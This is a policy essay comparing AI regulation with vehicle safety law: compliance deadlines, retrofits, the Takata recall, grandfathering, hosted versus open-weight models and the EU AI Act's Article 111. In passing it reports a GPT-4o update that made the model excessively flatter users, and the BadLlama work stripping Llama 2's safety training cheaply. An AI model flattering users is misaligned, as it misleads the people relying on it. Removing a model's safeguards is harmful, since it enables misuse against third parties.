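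The Act's timetable is similar to that of a car rule. The Commission proposed it in 2021, the EU published it in July 2024, and the last high-risk rules will apply in August 2028. That is about three years of negotiation and four of preparation, nearly the same as for backup cameras. But the technology changed far more during that time. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, so the Parliament and the member states added one during the negotiations. Those rules applied after only one year, well before the older high-risk rules.

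The American states gave companies months instead of years to comply. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Most California bills take effect on the January 1 after the governor signs them, so the three months came from the legislative calendar more than from any estimate of how long companies needed.

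New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 and was due to take effect 90 days later. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul thought the act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and signed it on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, moved the effective date to January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the delay gives developers more time to assess their obligations. The date had not changed as of mid-November 2026.

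Short lead times are reasonable for these laws because they mostly require documents and reports, which the largest developers already produced. Both laws also require a report before or when a company deploys a new or substantially modified model. Car standards similarly apply to newly built vehicles, but new AI models can come out every few months. A law that required engineering work would need a longer lead time. Adding a filter to a hosted model might take months, but protecting model weights from a foreign intelligence service can involve new buildings and hardware, and probably takes years.

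### Are formal standards too slow for AI?

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) argues that formal standards suit only mature technology. In 1991, NHTSA first asked what safety rules electric vehicles might need. It proposed a standard in 1998 and issued it in 2010, requiring that batteries not come loose, leak or shock rescuers. It is still working on rules for battery fires. A standard has to rest on test evidence and public comment, while a company can change software within days. An old standard can also block a better product. European buyers have been able to get cameras and screens in place of side mirrors since 2016, but American rules require mirrors.

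The commentary proposes leaving fast-changing technology to the 1966 Act's defect provisions, which let NHTSA pursue an unsafe design before anyone is hurt and without a specific standard. Guidance can fill some of the gap where there is no standard. For general-purpose AI models, the European Commission has not yet requested any standards and instead points developers to a code of practice. Following the code does not give them the presumption of compliance that following a standard would.

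The electric vehicle example is weaker than it looks, because very few Americans drove electric cars before 2010 and NHTSA had little reason to hurry. The same agency, under the same statute, finished the stability control rule in seven months. The mirror example is better, and it is a good reason for AI rules to specify results instead of a particular filter. Defect powers also have limits, since a recall can fix a bad airbag but could hardly have put airbags into cars that never had them. Carmakers have a federal duty to repair safety defects, but American AI developers have no general equivalent, so leaving AI safeguards to recalls would mean relying on a power that Congress has not created.

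The opposing view is that a fixed date creates the ability to comply, as Allied Chemical had said about airbags. On this view, a rule shouldn't wait for the technology to be ready, because the rule is needed to make it ready. In a small example from the government's side, New York opened registration for large developers and set up an enforcement unit in the weeks before the deadline, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

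But two airbag suppliers pulled out despite a firm date, and European standards bodies missed two deadlines. A date seems to work when the people who must do the work lose something by missing it. A carmaker that misses its deadline can't sell its cars. The European standards bodies lost nothing, and the delay would have hurt the companies waiting for the standards. Dates also become less effective when governments keep moving them, as they did with airbags. Setting the companies' deadline a fixed time after the test is published would be fairer, but it would reward anyone able to delay the test, so the rule would also need a final date.

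Fodouop (2023), in *The Road to Optimal Safety*, a note in the *New York University Law Review*, proposes a way to update safety standards faster. Under NHTSA's 2021 reporting order, companies describe each crash on a form with a box for a written account, although a self-driving car's sensors can record a terabyte of data in under an hour. Fodouop wants NHTSA to use that data to reconstruct each crash in a simulator, as the companies do, and to revise its standards based on what it learns. He argues that regulators could then control the risk better than lawsuits can, because it is hard to get information out of companies through litigation. His proposal covers driving software but not hardware failures.

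Revising a standard after each crash is an attractive idea, but unless Congress changed the 1966 Act, each revision would need a proposal, a comment period and normally at least 180 days before it took effect. A revision based on a single crash could also make other crashes more likely. Antilock brakes, for example, prevented some kinds of crashes but were followed by more of others. To check for this, the agency would have to replay many ordinary drives as well as the crash, which it could do in a simulator.

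The method might suit hosted AI models even better than cars. A developer can test a new version against the exact request that defeated a filter, along with thousands of harmless requests, at little cost. The method would not help with a catastrophe that has no smaller precursors, since the first revision would come too late. New York's law sets up a slower version of the same process. Developers must report critical safety incidents, and the new state office can adopt rules and ask for further information after an incident. From January 2028, the office must also publish a yearly report recommending any changes to the law.

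## Vehicles and models already in use

Federal safety standards cover only newly built vehicles, partly for engineering reasons. Stability control, for example, has to be tuned to a car's weight and suspension. A manufacturer can tune it for thousands of identical cars, but a garage would have to do it one car at a time, for models whose makers never tested them with the system. Another reason is that owners bought their cars in good faith under the rules at the time.

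### How long a new-vehicle rule takes to reach the road

S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) counts 289 million vehicles on U.S. roads and a little over 16 million new registrations in 2024. At that rate, a rule that covers every new vehicle reaches at most about 5.5 percent of vehicles after one year and 55 percent after ten. The real shares are lower, because drivers wreck some of the newer vehicles and the fleet is growing. Only about 4.5 percent of vehicles go to scrap each year. The average age has since reached 12.9 years, according to Autosphere's *Average Vehicle Age Hits Historic Record of 12.9 Years*, so the average vehicle on the road in 2026 dates from about 2013, five years before backup cameras became compulsory.

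The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an affiliate of IIHS, estimated that stability control took 16 years from its introduction to reach a quarter of registered vehicles and about 20 to reach half, according to Automotive Fleet. HLDI expected it to reach 95 percent after 34 years, in the early 2030s, about two decades after it became mandatory in all new cars. For side airbags, the figures were 10, 15 and 31 years.

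Requiring a safety feature in new vehicles speeds its spread through the fleet less than one might expect. HLDI (2015) projected that, at the existing pace, front-end crash prevention systems would not be available in 95 percent of registered vehicles until 2045. Requiring a feature in every 2016 model would have brought its 95 percent date forward by at most six years.

Many people die because of this delay. Around 2014, about three quarters of vehicles still lacked stability control. NHTSA's 2007 estimate of the lives the system would save in a fully equipped fleet implies that roughly 4,000 to 7,200 people died that year because older vehicles lacked it. The true number is probably lower, since people drive old cars fewer miles and NHTSA's later estimates of the system's effect were mostly smaller. Nobody had a cheap way to add stability control to an old car, so the exemption alone did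 not cause most of these deaths.

### Reflective tape on old trailers

Truck trailers are the clearest case of a retrofit, meaning a safety feature added to a product already in use. A driver may not see a trailer blocking a dark road in time. Between 1980 and 1985, NHTSA put reflective tape on a test fleet of trailers and found that cars ran into them at night 15 percent less often. The agency then required red and white tape or reflectors on new trailers from December 1, 1993.

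Trailers last about 14 years on average, and tank trailers about 20, so many older ones would have lacked reflective markings well into the 2000s. In *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (1999), the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), which then regulated trucking companies, required them to add tape or reflectors to older trailers by June 1, 2001, with six more months for the frames that carry shipping containers. According to the DOT announcement, this was the first time the agency had required trucking companies to bring old vehicles up to a new-vehicle standard. NHTSA (2001) expected almost every heavy trailer on the road to have the tape by that June, seven and a half years after the rule for new trailers.

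FHWA estimated that applying the tape to a trailer of 45 to 53 feet would cost about $314, of which $94 was for tape, $80 for four hours of labor and $140 for lost revenue while the trailer stood idle. It put the total cost for 815,000 trailers at $228 million and the benefits at $360 million, including 102 deaths and 1,766 injuries prevented over ten years. The American Trucking Associations put the lost revenue alone at $1 billion, assuming that every trailer would miss a load. FHWA answered that most companies could apply the tape during routine maintenance. It had no detailed data and used a simple formula for its own $140 estimate, but doubling that figure would still have left the benefits slightly above the cost.

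FHWA also considered giving the companies five years. About 313,000 trailers would then have left service before anyone had to treat them, which would have lowered the cost to $82 million, the benefits to $172 million and the deaths prevented to 51. The longer deadline had a higher ratio of benefits to costs, 2.1 against 1.6, but the shorter one had higher net benefits, $132 million against $90 million. The agency chose the shorter deadline.

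Some companies had been putting reflective tape on their trailers since the 1980s, often in colors other than the red and white that became standard. FHWA gave them ten years to switch, reasoning that an immediate deadline would punish companies for adding tape early. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected that mixed colors would make it harder for drivers to learn what the red and white pattern meant. The objection was fair, but carriers that expect to pay twice for adding a safety feature early will wait until it is required.

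Most trailers covered by the retrofit rule have worn out. In *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2025), FMCSA, the agency that now regulates trucking, proposed repealing the rule because the vast majority of trailers in use date from after 1993. Overdrive's *FMCSA finalizes removal, amendment of 12 of 18 ‘burdensome’ regs previously identified* does not list the repeal among the changes.

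A few months after the tape rule, FHWA declined to require that the same kind of trailer be retrofitted with the stronger rear guard required on new ones, which is meant to stop a car from sliding underneath. The truckers' association argued that a new guard might fail on an old frame, because manufacturers design the guard and the back of the trailer to absorb a crash together. Tape does not depend on the structure underneath, so it works on almost any trailer. The association also estimated that retrofitting about three million trailers would cost over $1 billion, a figure FHWA could not check. FHWA had no test data on the many older designs, so it could not say which ones needed replacing, and it considered the obstacles to getting such data "essentially insurmountable".

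### The Takata recall

Airbag inflators made by the Japanese supplier Takata could explode when the airbag fired and spray metal fragments at the people in the car. Honda recalled the first cars in 2008. By 2018 the recall covered about 37 million American vehicles from 19 manufacturers, with 50 million defective airbags, according to NHTSA. At least 22 people had died worldwide by March 2018.

| Date | Recalled in the United States | Share repaired |
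|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Almost 8 million cars | About 6 percent |
| October 2015 | 23.4 million airbags | 22.5 percent |
| March 2018 | About 50 million airbags | About 42 percent |

The first row comes from Insurance Journal's *8 Million Cars Recalled for Air Bags; Only 6% Repaired* (2014), the second from Cars.com's *Takata Recall Update* and the third from Claims Journal (2018). The recall kept growing, which held the percentages down, but the companies also missed NHTSA's target. NHTSA had ordered nearly 20 million repairs by the end of 2017, and more than 7 million of those airbags were still in cars after the deadline, according to SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Regulators Slam Low Takata Air Bag Recall Rate by Carmakers* (2018).

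A later NHTSA document says that about 50 million inflators have been "repaired or otherwise accounted for", which may include those in cars scrapped without repair. By then the recall had grown to about 67 million inflators. In September 2025, seventeen years after the first recall, Stellantis was still telling the owners of some 225,000 older vehicles not to drive them until a dealer had replaced the airbag.

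The repair was free and took a dealer an hour or two, so cost to the owner doesn't explain the delay. Parts were scarce at first because each inflator has to fit a particular car, and the companies sent what they had to the oldest and riskiest cars. After that, the companies had trouble finding owners and persuading them to come in. Many of the cars had changed hands several times, and no federal law required private owners to have the work done. Trucking companies, by contrast, were legally required to add the tape, had maintenance shops that could do it, and faced inspectors who could stop an untreated trailer at the roadside.

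Persistence greatly raised repair rates. Among a group of 2006 Ford Rangers that Ford had told owners not to drive, the share repaired rose from 6 percent in January 2018 to 82 percent that October. Manufacturers also stopped relying on mailed notices and used data analysis to find owners. In an ordinary recall, about two thirds of the cars get fixed, according to Automotive Fleet's *NHTSA Wants to Boost Recall Completion Rates* (2015). When the fix was optional and owners had to apply for it, as with the airbag on-off switches of 1997, fewer than one in a thousand applied.

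NHTSA processed 1,073 recalls in 2024. Mashaw and Harfst think that recalls have had no demonstrable effect on overall road safety, and they are probably right that few crashes result from defects. But replacing an airbag inflator that can kill the driver is clearly worth doing, even though national statistics would not show the benefit.

### Do exemptions keep old products in use?

Economists call an exemption for existing products grandfathering, and their main objection is that it rewards people for keeping the old product. Howard Gruenspecht made this argument about cars in *Differentiated Regulation* (1982). Stricter emission limits raise the price of new cars, so some owners keep their older, more polluting cars longer, and total pollution can rise for a few years after the limits tighten. Robert Stavins reviewed the evidence from several industries in *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental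 Regulation* (2006) and found that such rules slow the replacement of old equipment and raise the cost of cutting pollution.

In *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015) found that when used cars become 1 percent more valuable, owners scrap about 0.7 percent fewer of them. They calculated that this would cancel 13 to 16 percent of the fuel savings expected from tighter efficiency standards.

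Most safety features raise car prices too little to keep many old cars on the road. If a $100 device raises the price of a $50,000 car by 0.2 percent, and used cars gain value in the same proportion, owners scrap 0.14 percent fewer cars, or about 18,000 out of 13 million a year. By the same calculation, a $300 airbag on a $4,000 car in the 1970s would have reduced scrapping by about 5 percent. Carmakers could have used this argument against the airbag mandate, though it would also have been an argument for making airbags cheaper through mass production.

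The Clean Air Act exempted existing power plants from the limits on new ones unless their owners modified them. Nash and Revesz (2007) argue in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* that the exemption kept old, dirty plants running for decades. It also led to years of lawsuits over whether repairs were routine maintenance or modifications, and it made owners wary of improvements that might end their exemption.

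### Hosted models and open-weight models

The usual reasons for exempting old cars are much weaker for a hosted model, which runs on its provider's servers. The provider has one product to change and does not have to track down owners. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users excessively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and took about a day to restore the old version for hundreds of millions of people. A provider can also add a misuse filter centrally, because the filter works outside the model.

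That speed also means a faulty update can reach every user in one afternoon, whereas a faulty airbag design spreads only as fast as the factory builds cars. A law that required every provider to install a new filter by one date would expose all their users to the filter's mistakes at once. A provider can reduce the risk by first switching the filter on for a small share of traffic, which no carmaker could do with a retrofit.

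Hosted models also leave service quickly. The table uses dates from the retirement pages that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for developers.

| Model | Released | Retired | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | January 2024 | 13 months |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | January 2026 | 22 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | June 2024 | October 2025 | 16 months |
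| GPT-4.5 preview | February 2025 | July 2025 | 5 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 months |

Some hosted models last longer, and OpenAI was still offering the June 2023 version of GPT-4 two years after its release. But if most are retired within two years, a rule covering only new models would apply to most use in about that time, compared with two decades for cars. Exempting existing models would therefore do limited harm, but there would also be little need for it. Providers have little reason to keep offering an old model just to avoid a rule, since customers move to newer, more capable ones.

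Changing an old model can still cause problems for its users. A company may have tested its product against one version, which is why providers sell access to fixed versions and announce retirements in advance. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. These are good reasons to give users some notice, perhaps a few months, but not to exempt old models permanently.

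None of this works for an open-weight model, because the developer can't change or delete downloaded copies and usually doesn't know who has them. Owners of cars with Takata airbags were hard to reach, but every car had an identification number and a registered owner. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and other users who had copies reposted it.

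Users can also remove a safeguard that came with the model. Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) report in *BadLlama* that they undid the safety training of a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Car owners can disable safety equipment too, as many did with the interlock, but doing so mostly endangers the people in one car.

Downloaded copies of a model don't wear out as cars do, so they can last indefinitely. People lose interest in an old model as better ones come out, but someone with a harmful purpose can keep using it, and may get more out of it as the software around it improves. Unlike the oldest cars on the road, which are generally the most dangerous to ride in, the oldest AI models are generally the least dangerous because they are usually less capable than new ones.

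The trailer rule offers a partial remedy, because it placed the duty on the companies that operated the trailers instead of the manufacturers. Many people use open-weight models through a cloud company that runs them for a fee. A law could require that company to filter requests or monitor agents, regardless of who trained the model. Inspectors could check a few dozen large operators much more easily than every download. The law would cover businesses and casual users but not people who run a copy on a private computer, and those people probably include the ones a filter against weapons is meant to stop.

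### Article 111 of the EU AI Act

Article 111 of the EU AI Act, as amended in 2026, sets out what happens to AI already on the market when the rules begin to apply.

| Product | On the market before | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for uses such as hiring | December 2, 2027 | None, unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 | None, unless the design changes significantly |
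| High-risk systems meant for public authorities | The same dates | Comply by August 2, 2030 |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Comply by August 2, 2027 |
| Systems that generate images, audio, video or text | August 2, 2026 | Mark their output by December 2, 2026 |

The bans on certain practices have no exemption for old systems. They can't have one, because a system for exploiting vulnerable people is unacceptable even if it was already on sale.

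The rules for private high-risk systems resemble those for cars but are more generous. A car built after a rule's effective date has to comply even if the model was designed earlier. When the European Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025, it explained that a provider that had lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the requirements took effect could keep selling units of the same type, provided the design did not change. A hiring program that first went on sale in November 2027 could gain new customers for years without meeting the requirements. An equivalent rule for cars would have let Honda keep building the 1987 Accord without an airbag for as long as people bought it.

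The condition about significant changes also resembles the power plant case. Software companies update their products often, so most systems should eventually lose the exemption. But a provider that wants to keep it has a reason to avoid large improvements, including ones that would make the system fairer or safer. The Act's recitals equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", broadly a change that the provider did not plan for and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. Lawyers will argue about which changes qualify, as they did about boiler repairs. Lawmakers could partly solve this by stating that a change made only to reduce risk never ends the exemption.

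A permanent exemption seems hard to justify for a hosted hiring program. Its provider can change the program for every customer, and the Act already requires public authorities' systems to comply by 2030. A fixed end date for private systems would require them to comply too, as the two-year deadline did for trailers. The best argument against an end date is that some required records, such as those of how the provider chose its training data, may be impossible to reconstruct years later.

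Existing general-purpose models do have a deadline, with two years to comply. That seems reasonable, but the deadline will affect few hosted models. Every model in the table of retirements came out before August 2025 and had been withdrawn by its provider by February 2026, eighteen months before the deadline. The duty will matter more for models that stay in use longer, mainly open-weight ones, whose developers can publish documents but cannot alter the copies people already have.

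### Safeguards built in during training

Some safeguards can't be added after training, even to a hosted model. One is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered texts related to biological weapons out of the data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the subject, over ten times better than models with safeguards added after training, and showed no measurable loss of other abilities. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training. However, the models could still use dangerous information if someone included it in a request.

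Removing dangerous texts from a model's training data is the AI counterpart of the rear guard that engineers had to design together with the trailer. Suppose that retraining a model without those texts costs $200 million and that its provider plans to retire it in a year. At $10 million a life, retraining is worth the cost only if it prevents at least 20 expected deaths in that year, which equals cutting the chance of an incident that kills 1,000 people by two percentage points. If an ordinary misuse filter has already removed most of the danger, retraining will prevent far fewer deaths. The European Commission took a similar view in its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. Providers of models released before August 2025 need not retrain them where that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify the gap.

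If a hosted model lacks a required safeguard, an outside filter and a retirement date can substitute for it. The case for an exemption is weaker if the model is both highly capable and likely to stay in service for years, or if tests show that people regularly get past the filter. In either case, the regulator might reasonably order the provider to withdraw the model. Retraining an open-weight model creates a safer version but leaves the original in circulation, so the requirement works only if it applies before release.

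The cutoff date is therefore important. If a rule applied to every model released after a certain day, a developer that had already spent months training a model would have to start again. Basing the cutoff on when training began would avoid this waste. However, while carmakers must print the month and year of manufacture on each car's certification label, only the developer knows when a training run started. Developers could also start runs early to beat the deadline, then release the models with open weights, after which nobody could recall them.
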